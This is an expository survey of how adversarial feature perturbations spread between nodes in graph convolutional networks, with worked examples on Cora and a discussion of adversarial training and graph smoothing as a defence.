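# Graph smoothness and the spread of adversarial perturbations between nodes, with adversarial regularisation as a defence

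## Graph convolution, smoothness and adversarial training

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Scientific papers and the citations between them form a graph, as do people and their friendships. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that predicts something about each node from its own data and that of the nodes around it. One of the best-known designs is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Each of its layers replaces a node's representation (the list of numbers that stands for the node in the model) with a weighted combination of its own and its neighbours' representations. Connected nodes therefore tend to receive similar predictions, a property called graph smoothness.

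The same mixing lets an attacker change one node's data to alter the predictions for other nodes. In an early study of such attacks, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) suggested that basing predictions on many nodes at once might make them harder to disrupt, or might allow the manipulation of a single node to spread to many others. Researchers have since argued for both positions, and the training methods they propose as a defence differ accordingly.

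### Classifying papers from a few labels

*A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes Cora as a collection of 2,708 scientific papers, each belonging to one of seven subfields of AI. Each paper has 1,433 numerical features, which record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Citations between papers form the edges of the graph. In the node classification task, a model is given the subfields of a few papers and must predict those of the others.

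In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled Cora papers per subfield, or 140 in all, about 5% of the collection. They used another 500 papers for tuning and measured accuracy on a further 1,000, so one percentage point of accuracy on Cora is ten papers.

Citations help with this task because papers tend to cite papers from their own area. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a class, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) measures homophily with the edge homophily ratio $h$, the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The edge counts in *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (2023) give a ratio of about 0.81 for Cora, so roughly one citation in five links papers from different subfields.

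### The two-layer GCN

Kipf and Welling's model computes all its predictions in one expression:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\big(S\,\text{ReLU}(S X W_0)\,W_1\big)$$

$X$ is the table of features, with one row per paper and one column per word. Training adjusts the weight tables $W_0$ and $W_1$. $W_0$ turns a paper's 1,433 word entries into a much shorter hidden representation, and $W_1$ turns that into seven scores, one per subfield. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Softmax converts a paper's seven scores into probabilities that add up to one, so each row of $Z$ is the prediction for one paper.

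All the mixing between papers happens in $S$, the propagation matrix. Its construction starts from the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever a citation links two papers (in either direction) and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ connects every paper to itself as well, giving $\tilde{A} = A + I$. The last step scales each entry down according to how many connections the two papers have:

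$$S = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}} \text{ for connected } i \text{ and } j$$

Here $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of connections of paper $i$, including its self-connection, and $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of these numbers. Suppose paper $i$ has three citation links, so that $\tilde{d}_i = 4$, and one of them leads to a paper $j$ with eight links, so that $\tilde{d}_j = 9$. When the convolution updates paper $i$, it gives $i$'s own representation a weight of 1/4 and $j$'s a weight of $1/\sqrt{36} = 1/6$. If $j$ had 99 links, its weight would be 1/20.

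This exchange along edges is called message passing. The formula contains $S$ twice, so the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two edges away, including those it cites, those that cite it, and the papers linked to these by a citation. These nodes make up the paper's receptive field. If the citations stay fixed, an attacker who edits only papers outside the receptive field cannot change the prediction.

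Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is a sum over the labelled papers of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct subfield. Unlabelled papers have no term in this sum, but their words still affect it through $S$ whenever they lie near a labelled paper.

Without $S$, the formula describes an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper by its words alone. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, compared the two versions on Cora with 20 labels per class. The ordinary two-layer network reached 55.9% accuracy and the GCN 79.8%. Even a single layer with the mixing step reached 70.8%.

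### Two ways to obtain smoothness

Before GCNs, researchers commonly built smoothness into a model by adding a term to its training loss. The usual choice is the graph Laplacian penalty,

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the prediction for node $i$. The factor $A_{ij}$ removes every pair without an edge, which leaves the squared differences between the predictions of connected nodes. (The sum visits each edge twice, once from each end, but a constant factor makes no difference, because a tunable weight multiplies the whole term.) Take two linked papers and, for simplicity, two subfields. If the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one paper and (0.5, 0.5) for the other, the squared difference is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Identical predictions would cost nothing, and flatly opposed ones, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would cost 2.

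Kipf and Welling dropped this term because it assumes that connected nodes probably share a label, and they objected that an edge may carry information other than similarity. Their model instead has the graph in its architecture and trains on the labelled nodes alone. This architecture still smooths the features. Li and colleagues showed that multiplying by $S$ is a form of Laplacian smoothing, an older technique that replaces each point's value with a weighted average over the point and its neighbours. They also proved that if this is repeated indefinitely, the features of every node within each connected part of the graph converge to values that depend only on the node's number of connections, which erases whatever distinguished the classes. This over-smoothing is one reason why GCNs usually have few layers.

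*Graph Adversarial Training* (Feng, He et al., 2019) treats the penalty and the architecture as two implementations of the same smoothness constraint. This is reasonable for classification on clean data, but the two behave quite differently under attack. When an ordinary network, which takes only a paper's own words as input, is trained with the Laplacian penalty, the citations influence its weights but are not used after training. Tampering with the words of a neighbouring paper at that point does not affect the prediction for this one. A GCN uses $S$ in every prediction, so the same tampering does affect it.

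Smoothing of either kind relies on homophily. Zhu and colleagues built synthetic versions of Cora with different values of $h$. At $h = 0.7$, a GCN classified 84.5% of nodes correctly, compared with 71.7% for a network that ignored the edges. At $h = 0.1$, where 90% of edges join nodes of different classes, the GCN's accuracy fell to 37.1%, while the other network's was 74.9%.

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

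An adversarial perturbation is a small change $r$ to a model's input, chosen to alter the prediction as much as possible. Its size is usually limited to at most $\epsilon$, written $\lVert r \rVert \leq \epsilon$. The size can be the Euclidean length of $r$ or its largest entry in absolute value.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes work. Suppose a unit in the network adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average magnitude $m$, and an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then rises by $\epsilon m n$. Each input changes only slightly, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. For Cora's 1,433 word entries, shifts of 0.01 each would add up to about 14 times the average weight magnitude.

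The standard defence is to train on such perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert r \rVert \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + r, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to an input $x$ with label $y$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer minimisation trains the model's parameters $\theta$ as usual, but on the attacked inputs. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2019) write the same problem for a GCN in *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification*, with the perturbations applied to the features of labelled nodes.

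Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for a neural network, so in practice one approximates it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input entry grows. For a small $r$ the loss rises by about $g \cdot r$, and the best $r$ of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ points straight along the gradient:

$$r \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

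With two features, $g = (3, 4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives $r = (0.06, 0.08)$ and an estimated rise in the loss of 0.5. If the limit applies to the largest entry of $r$ instead, each entry of $r$ is $\epsilon$ times the sign of the matching gradient entry. Here that gives $r = (0.1, 0.1)$ and an estimated rise of 0.7. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this second rule as the fast gradient sign method. Either rule requires one extra backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues preferred a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. A model that withstands the one-step attack may still fail against projected gradient descent.

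On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of inputs perturbed by their method, and that adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the benefit came from choosing the worst direction for the perturbation.

Adversarial training also made the models slightly better at classifying clean digits, reducing one network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The same procedure can therefore raise both clean accuracy and robustness, but these are separate quantities, so a paper that reports only a gain in clean accuracy doesn't show whether robustness improved.

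### Measuring disagreement between predictions

Adversarial training in this form needs the correct label $y$, and on Cora 95% of the papers have none during training. Researchers get around this by comparing one prediction with another. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the classes is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

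For the two linked papers from before, with $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives about 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. If $p$ puts all its probability on the correct class, the divergence is minus the logarithm of $q$'s probability for that class, which is again the cross-entropy loss.

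The methods differ in which two predictions they compare. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) compares a node's predictions before and after a perturbation. Graph adversarial training (GraphAT), the method of Feng and colleagues, compares the perturbed node's prediction with those of its neighbours.

### What the attacker can change, and when

A feature perturbation alters the data attached to nodes, such as the word entries of a paper in Cora. An edge perturbation adds or removes edges, which in Cora are citations. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) also lists the injection of fake nodes. Zügner and colleagues call an attack direct when the attacker manipulates the target node itself, and an influencer attack when the attacker manipulates only other nodes. For example, a fraudster carries out an influencer attack by hijacking a few accounts to change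 how the model classifies an account he does not control.

Edges are either present or absent, so an attack on them is limited by a maximum number of changes, called a budget, rather than by a length $\epsilon$. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a budget of only 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, allows 798 changes, while the average node has just 5.68 connections. Without a separate limit per node, the attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods. Word entries are also binary, since a word either occurs in a paper or does not, but a gradient step changes them by fractions, and the result may not correspond to any text that someone could write.

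Edge attacks have received most of the attention. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes how an attacker can alter a prediction in a distant part of the graph by changing a single well-chosen edge. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that most defences address structure and that progress against feature perturbations has been limited. GraphAT and VAT both perturb features rather than edges.

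Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training so that the resulting model is faulty.

In transductive learning the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. Kipf and Welling work in this setting, as do Feng and colleagues. In inductive learning the model must classify nodes that were absent from training. GraphSAGE, the method from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), does this. For Cora, the inductive task would be to classify papers that appear after training.

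Transductive learning is poorly suited to evaluating robustness to evasion. Zügner and colleagues noted that a transductive model trains on the same graph it will classify, so the realistic threat is poisoning, where the attacker changes the graph before training. Gosch and colleagues proved that a transductive model can achieve perfect robustness to evasion by storing the clean graph during training and using that copy at test time instead of the graph it receives. Its predictions never change and it keeps its clean accuracy, so a transductive evaluation would rate it perfectly robust, even though this is not a meaningful defence. The method fails in the inductive setting because the stored copy does not contain the new nodes. *EvA* (2025), a paper on edge attacks, also warns that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness.

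### The datasets

Four datasets recur in this literature. Kipf and Welling took them, and their splits into training and test nodes, from *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (2016), and report the following figures.

| Dataset | Contents | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Labelled for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Papers linked by citations | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 5.2% |
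| Citeseer | Papers linked by citations | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3.6% |
| Pubmed | Papers linked by citations | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 0.3% |
| NELL | Entities and relations from a knowledge graph (bipartite) | 65,755 | 266,144 | 210 | 0.1% |

The three citation networks have similar homophily. The ratios calculated from the edge counts in *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* are about 0.74 for Citeseer and 0.80 for Pubmed, close to Cora's 0.81. Good results on all three are therefore little evidence that a method works on graphs with weak homophily.

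NELL, by contrast, is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". To turn these into an ordinary graph, Kipf and Welling follow earlier practice and split each relation into two nodes, one for each end, then connect each entity to the node for its end. The resulting graph is bipartite, with every edge joining one of 9,891 entity nodes to one of 55,864 relation nodes. Only entities have class labels, and Kipf and Welling train on one labelled example per class. No two entities are neighbours, so the assumption that connected nodes share a class does not apply to any edge of NELL. The nearest nodes that could share an entity's class are two edges away.

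## The case that smoothing spreads perturbations

Feng and colleagues expect graph neural networks to be more fragile than ordinary ones. A GCN learns from labelled examples as other neural networks do, so it is just as sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in the input. It also builds each node's representation from those of connected nodes, so any perturbation of those nodes affects it too.

They illustrate this with a four-node graph in which an attacker perturbs the features of nodes 1, 2 and 4 but not those of node 3. The model misclassifies nodes 1 and 2 because their own features have changed, which could happen in any neural network. It also misclassifies node 3, because message passing carries the neighbours' perturbations into its representation. The example is an explanatory drawing, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

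Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarially regularized graph attention networks for inductive learning on partially labeled graphs*, also argue that, because of Laplacian smoothing, manipulating one node or edge may mislead the predictions for related nodes. Some of the errors they consider are accidental, such as misspelt or missing words in a scientific paper. Their robustness test adds random noise to a share of the nodes, and doesn't distinguish between noise in a node's own features and noise it receives from its neighbours.

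The argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that perturbing one node changes the predictions for others, which is easy to establish. The second is that message passing makes the damage larger than it would be in a network without a graph. Whether this is true depends on the graph, the trained weights and the limits placed on the attacker.

### How a change at one node reaches another

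The mechanism is easiest to see without the ReLU step. The two weight tables then merge into one, $W = W_0 W_1$, and the scores before the softmax are simply $S^2 X W$. Zügner and colleagues use this simplified model to plan their attacks. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the features of node $v$, the scores of node $u$ change by

$$\Delta_u = (S^2)_{uv}\;\delta W$$

The factor $(S^2)_{uv}$ is a number that depends only on the graph, while $\delta W$ is a list of score changes, one per class, that depends only on the attacker's choice of $\delta$ and the weights. Every node the perturbation reaches therefore receives the same pattern of score changes, scaled by its own value of $(S^2)_{uv}$.

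Take a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, with self-connections. The end nodes have two connections each and the middle node has three, so

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 0 \\ 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/3 & 1/\sqrt{6} \\ 0 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the attacker perturbs node 1. In each of the two layers, the change can stay where it is or cross one edge. Multiplying the entries of $S$ along each route from node 1 to a given node, then adding the products, gives that node's factor.

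| Node reached | Routes from node 1 | Total factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→1→1 (0.250) and 1→2→1 (0.167) | 0.417 |
| 2 | 1→1→2 (0.204) and 1→2→2 (0.136) | 0.340 |
| 3 | 1→2→3 (0.167) | 0.167 |

Node 3 has no edge to node 1, yet its scores move 40% as far as those of node 1 itself. In a network without message passing, the factors would be 1, 0 and 0. The GCN thus exposes nodes 2 and 3 to an attack that could not otherwise touch them. (It also weakens the effect on node 1, which is where the opposing case begins.)

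An attacker can use the same formula to choose which words to change. Let node 3 be the target, and suppose the weights for a certain word favour the wrong class over the right one by 2 points. Adding that word to node 3 shifts the balance between the two classes by about 0.83. Adding it to node 2 instead shifts the balance by 0.68, and adding it to node 1 by 0.33. If the right class leads by 0.5, one word at node 2 is enough to change the prediction, but an attacker who controls only node 1 needs a second word of similar strength. Zügner and colleagues rank possible word changes by this product of a graph factor and a weight difference.

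### What ReLU and the trained weights change

In the real network, each route passes through the hidden units of its middle node. ReLU transmits a small change through a unit whose input is positive and blocks it at a unit whose input is negative. For a small $\delta$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta_u \approx \sum_k S_{uk}\,S_{kv}\;\delta\, W_0 M_k W_1$$

where $k$ runs over the possible middle nodes and $M_k$ is a diagonal table with a 1 for each active hidden unit at node $k$ and a 0 for each inactive one. If every unit is active, this reduces to the earlier formula. On the path, the only route from node 1 to node 3 leads through node 2. If the hidden units that respond to $\delta$ are inactive at node 2, a small change at node 1 doesn't reach node 3 at all, although a larger one may switch those units on.

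The trained weights determine how much a given change affects the scores of the nodes it reaches. If the weights map $\delta$ to zero, it has no effect at any node. If they turn it into a score change of 3, a graph factor of 0.167 still leaves a change of 0.5 at the far end of the path. A small graph factor therefore does not guarantee safety, because large weights can offset it. Whether the prediction changes also depends on how far the correct class led before the perturbation.

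### Influence as a random walk

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, give a more general account of which nodes matter to a prediction. They were studying why deeper GCNs perform worse, not attacks, but they measure what an attacker would want to know. Their influence score of node $y$ on node $x$ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of $x$'s final representation with respect to $y$'s input features. Dividing each score by the total over all nodes gives $x$'s influence distribution, which is each node's share of the influence on $x$.

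They prove that, in expectation, this distribution equals that of a random walk. The walker starts at $x$ and takes one step per layer, choosing with equal probability among its current node and that node's neighbours. After two steps from node 3 on the three-node path, the walker is at node 1 with probability 1/6 and at nodes 2 and 3 with probability 5/12 each. Node 2's features therefore influence the prediction for node 3 as much as node 3's own features do.

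The theorem applies to a GCN that takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours. The symmetric scaling in Kipf and Welling's $S$ multiplies the two-step probability by $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u/\tilde{d}_v}$, where $v$ is the node influencing $u$. Xu and colleagues note that this makes little difference when the two nodes have similar numbers of connections. However, it strengthens the influence of sparsely connected nodes on highly connected ones.

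The proof also assumes that every route through the network is active with the same probability, which removes ReLU's effect on the shares. Xu and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat simplifying. As a check, they plotted the influence distributions of trained GCNs beside those of random walks and found the two close.

The random walk indicates where in the graph a target is exposed to attack. Xu and colleagues describe social networks as a densely connected core with tree-like fringes. A walk that starts in the core spreads over almost the whole core within a few steps, so a deep GCN gives many nodes a small influence on each prediction there. A walk that starts in the fringe stays among a few nodes, so each has a larger share of the influence. An attacker with one account would therefore do better against a target in the fringe, provided the account is close to it. Because the shares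 always add up to one, the theorem supports the claim that perturbations reach other nodes but does not show whether they are amplified.

### Perturbing many nodes at once

Feng and colleagues' drawing has three attacked nodes, and their argument is stronger with several attacked nodes than with one. If an attacker applies the same $\delta$ to nodes 1 and 2 of the path, the scores of node 3 move by $0.167 + 0.340 = 0.507$ times $\delta W$. Applying $\delta$ to node 3 directly would move them by only $0.417$ times $\delta W$. Perturbing nearby nodes can therefore change a node's scores more than applying the same perturbation to the node itself.

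The effect is larger at hubs. If a hub is linked to 99 nodes that have no other links, and an attacker applies $\delta$ to all 99 but not to the hub, the hub's scores move by about 3.6 times $\delta W$. In a network with the same weights but no graph, this attack would not change the hub's scores, and applying $\delta$ directly to the hub would move them by $\delta W$. Message passing amplifies the perturbation here because the symmetric scaling gives each sparsely connected neighbour more weight than an average would.

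The attacker in this example had to perturb 99 nodes, though, and limiting the total size of the perturbation over the whole graph changes the result. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) derive the exact best attack under this limit for a GCN without ReLU. The attack pushes every node in the same feature direction, the one that the combined weights magnify most. It perturbs each node in proportion to $\sqrt{\tilde{d}}$, the square root of its number of connections. On the three-node path, the sizes of the perturbations would be in the ratio $\sqrt{2} : \sqrt{3} : \sqrt{2}$.

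Multiplying this pattern by $S$ returns the same pattern, so it passes through any number of layers without loss. No other pattern grows either, because the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is 1. Message passing therefore cannot increase the total perturbation across all nodes, so any increase in that total comes from the weights. Message passing can still amplify the perturbation at a single hub when the attacker has a separate allowance for each node, as in Feng and colleagues' method, but not across the whole graph when the attacker has one allowance for everything.

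The coordination matters in practice. On graphs with continuous features, Mafi and colleagues replaced either the allocation across nodes or the feature direction with a random one, and the damage fell by a factor of four to five. The optimum without ReLU is not in general an upper limit for the real network, although they state that it is. For example, suppose a single input $x$ feeds two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and the output adds the two units. Without ReLU the output is always $x - x = 0$, so no attack can change it. With ReLU the output is $|x|$, which an attacker can change easily. A safe limit has to multiply the norms of the separate weight matrices.

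Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, derive a limit of this kind. They consider the probability that a perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ moves the output by more than a threshold $\sigma$. For a GCN with $L$ layers, this probability is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\;\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert\;\sum_u \hat{w}_u$$

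where $\hat{w}_u$ adds up all walks of length $L-1$ from node $u$, each scaled down by the number of connections of the nodes along it. They conclude that feature attacks can do more harm in dense graphs, because message passing carries the perturbation along more walks.

However, uneven connections matter more in these bounds than density does. If all nodes have the same number of links, the scaling cancels the number of walks exactly, and $\hat{w}_u$ is 1 for every node. A ring, where each node has two links, therefore has the same value as a graph in which every node is linked to every other. More generally, the sum of $\hat{w}_u$ cannot exceed the number of nodes. Abbahaddou and colleagues also give a version of the bound that uses the largest $\hat{w}_u$ instead of the sum, which can grow, most of all at hubs with many sparsely connected neighbours.

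### Attacks that leave the target untouched

Attacks that perturb only nodes other than the target provide the most direct evidence that perturbations spread between nodes. If the model is already trained, these attacks can succeed only through message passing.

Zügner and colleagues tested influencer attacks on 40 correctly classified target nodes per run: the ten the model classified most confidently, the ten it classified least confidently, and twenty chosen at random. For each target, the attacker could manipulate five randomly chosen neighbours. The attacks succeeded, although less readily than direct attacks on the target. Because the attacker could change edges as well as word features, the results don't show how much of the damage spread through features alone.

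Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced PoisonProbe, an attack that changes only the features of a single node and leaves all edges unchanged. Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, it is an evasion attack, because it works against an already trained network. It searches for the smallest change to that node that makes the GCN assign a particular wrong class to the target. To do this, it minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the wrong class has the highest score, then adjusts the penalty's weight to find smaller changes that still work.

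Takahashi ran 200 such attacks for each setting, choosing the target, the wrong class and the perturbed node at random. The table gives the success rates on Cora-ML, then on Citeseer.

| Edges between perturbed node and target | Two-layer GCN | Three-layer GCN | Four-layer GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 92% / 100% | not tested | not tested |
| 3 | 0% / 8% | 54% / 87% | not tested |
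| 4 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 6% | 17% / 64% |

Each added layer extends the attacker's reach by one edge, as the receptive field implies. Attacks from the boundary of that field also succeed less often as the distance grows. The 8% and 6% success rates on Citeseer are odd because the perturbed nodes lay outside the receptive field. Something other than message passing must have caused them, so the other rates may be slightly too high as well.

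Choosing the perturbed node with care raised the two-edge success rate on Cora-ML from 92% to 99%. Takahashi scores each candidate by how well the nodes between it and the target would transmit its signal. For a candidate two edges away, the score is the sum of $1/d_k$ over the nodes $k$ that link it to the target, where $d_k$ is the number of neighbours of $k$. An intermediate node with few neighbours passes on more of what it receives. This is nearly the same quantity as $(S^2)_{uv}$, which for nodes two edges apart is

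$$(S^2)_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}\sum_k \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_k}$$

In 85% of cases on Cora-ML and 90% on Citeseer, the candidate with the best score also needed the smallest change. Across all candidates, the rank correlation between score and required change was 0.92 on Cora-ML and 0.96 on Citeseer. These attacks were run against trained networks with ReLU, so the simplified formula appears to describe real GCNs quite well.

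The success rates are less impressive considering how large the perturbations can be. Takahashi observes that message passing damps a perturbation on its way to a distant target, so the attacker has to start with a larger one. He set no explicit perturbation budget, so his overall success rates include perturbations of any size that keep each feature between 0 and 1.

A change of size 1 equals adding or removing one word, though the attack may split it into fractional changes to many words. With changes limited to that size, attacks from a random direct neighbour succeeded more than 90% of the time on Cora-ML. The rate was about 40% from a random node two edges away and about 65% from the best-scoring one. Small changes to a direct neighbour are therefore a serious threat to these networks, but the 92% and 99% success rates from two edges away depend partly on large changes.

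Takahashi reports an average change of 4.8 for the best-scoring node on Cora-ML and 44.7 for the worst-scoring one. These figures are probably squared Euclidean lengths, because a change to 1,433 features between 0 and 1 cannot have a length above 38. If so, they correspond to adding or removing about 5 and 45 words.

Takahashi also ran a more constrained attack, Zügner and colleagues' influencer attack, from a single direct neighbour. It succeeded less often, in 68% of cases on Cora-ML and 55% on Citeseer. That attack makes one whole change at a time, whereas PoisonProbe can adjust all the features at once and by fractions. Part of PoisonProbe's advantage thus comes from feature values that no real document could have.

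This objection is weaker where features are continuous measurements. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) applies the same idea to graphs of sensors, where a detector looks for abnormal readings. The attacker perturbs a limited number of influencer nodes, keeps the changes within a budget and does not modify the target directly.

Takahashi also counted infections, his term for other nodes whose predictions changed as a side effect. On Cora-ML, an attack from a random direct neighbour changed the predictions of 11 other nodes on average, with a median of 4, and only 2% of these attacks changed none. Attacks from two edges away, which needed larger perturbations, changed 22 on average. Adding a penalty on infections to the search barely reduced these numbers. Zügner and colleagues had raised the possibility of such a cascade, and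 here editing one node caused it.

### Amplification in a generalisation bound

Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026) also write, in the introduction to *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, that message passing can propagate and amplify local perturbations. Their theorem instead concerns the robust generalisation gap, which is how much higher a model's error under attack is on new graphs than on its training graphs.

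A PAC-Bayesian analysis limits such a gap based on how much a model's output changes when its trained weights shift at random. If the output hardly moves, the model cannot depend on finely tuned weights that happen to suit the training data. Liang and colleagues therefore analyse sensitivity to the weights, and do not measure how far a change in one node's features moves the prediction for another.

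For a GCN with $L$ layers and $C$ classes that trained on $m$ graphs, their limit on the gap is, apart from a logarithmic term, proportional to

$$\frac{L\,\sqrt{C}\,(B+\epsilon)\,\beta^{L-1}\,\lVert w\rVert}{\gamma\,\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest permitted length of a node's feature vector, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit per node, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the correct class must outscore every other class to avoid counting as a training error. $\beta$ is the typical factor by which one layer's weights can magnify their input, and $\lVert w\rVert$ measures the overall size of the weights after all layers are rescaled to that common factor. Earlier bounds contained a term that grew with the width of the hidden layers. Liang and colleagues replace it with the number of classes, which is usually much smaller.

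The attack affects this expression only through $B + \epsilon$. With $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it raises the bound by 10%, whatever the graph looks like. The propagation matrix contributes a factor of at most 1, for the same reason as in Mafi and colleagues' analysis. Liang and colleagues allow the attacker to rewire the graph completely, and they acknowledge that the bound is the same however the edges are changed.

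The theorem is also about classifying whole graphs, where the model averages over all nodes before it predicts, so it doesn't apply directly to predictions for single nodes. Its bound grows with depth, most steeply when $\beta$ exceeds 1, but bounds for ordinary deep networks contain the same product of weight norms. The amplification in the theorem therefore comes from the weights, and the paper doesn't prove the claim in its introduction that message passing amplifies perturbations.

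## The case that smoothing weakens perturbations, and when each case holds

Averaging over neighbours can also correct the classification of a node that an attacker has corrupted. Suppose nine papers of the same class all cite one another, so that $S$ gives each of them the average of all nine. Based on each paper's own words, the right class leads by 1 point. An attacker then rewrites one paper so that the right class is 5 points behind. A network that ignores citations misclassifies this paper, but the GCN uses the average lead, (8 − 5)/9 ≈ 0.33, and still classifies all nine correctly.

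If the attacker rewrites a second paper in the same way, the average lead becomes (7 − 10)/9 = −0.33. Averaging protected against the smaller attack, but now it spreads the error to the seven papers the attacker didn't change. The GCN gets all nine papers wrong, while the network without citations gets only two wrong.

### Graph convolution as a low-pass filter

NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, argue for averaging by treating it as a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow variations in a signal and removes the fast ones. On a graph, the signal is the value of one feature at every node, and its frequency is high if connected nodes have very different values. NT and Maehara assume that the true features have low frequency and that random noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Under these assumptions, the filter removes much of the noise and little of the true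 features.

The frequencies are the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $I - S$, which lie between 0 and 2. Each frequency has a matching pattern of values over the nodes, and multiplying that pattern by $S$ scales it by $1 - \lambda$. The three-node path from the previous section has three such patterns, and every perturbation of a feature is a mixture of them.

| Values at nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Frequency $\lambda$ | Left after one layer | Left after two layers |
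|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41, 1.73, 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1.73, −2.83, 1.73 | 7/6 | −1/6 | 1/36 |

Two layers almost eliminate the pattern in which neighbours have opposite signs, but they leave the smoothest pattern unchanged. Mafi and colleagues derived this smoothest pattern as the best attack. The filter therefore works well against perturbations that differ from node to node, but an attacker who can perturb all the nodes has no reason to use them.

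Without self-connections, the path's frequencies would be 0, 1 and 2, and an alternating pattern would pass through the convolution at full strength with its sign reversed. The same happens on any bipartite graph, such as NELL, so the convolution is a low-pass filter there only because of the self-connections. NT and Maehara prove that adding self-connections lowers every nonzero frequency.

They also derive how much noise remains. For a plain average repeated $k$ times, the error in recovering the true features is, with high probability, at most about

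$$\sqrt{k\,\lambda_{\max}}\;\lVert \bar{X} \rVert \;+\; c\,\sqrt{R(2k)}\;\lVert Z \rVert$$

where $\bar{X}$ stands for the true features, $\lambda_{\max}$ for their highest frequency and $Z$ for the noise, and $c$ depends on how certain the bound has to be. The first term is the damage that smoothing does to the signal, and it grows with $k$. The second is the leftover noise. $R(2k)$ is the probability that a random walk is back where it started after $2k$ steps, and it falls as nodes gain neighbours. On the three-node path with $k = 2$ it is 0.354, so the noise shrinks to about 60% of its original size. Among the nine papers that all cite one another it is 1/9, and the noise shrinks to a third.

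To check their assumption, NT and Maehara rebuilt the features of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed from only their lowest frequencies and trained an ordinary two-layer network on them. Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest 20% of the spectrum, and on Cora, adding higher frequencies only lowered it. So most of the information that identifies a paper's class is in the low frequencies, which smoothing preserves.

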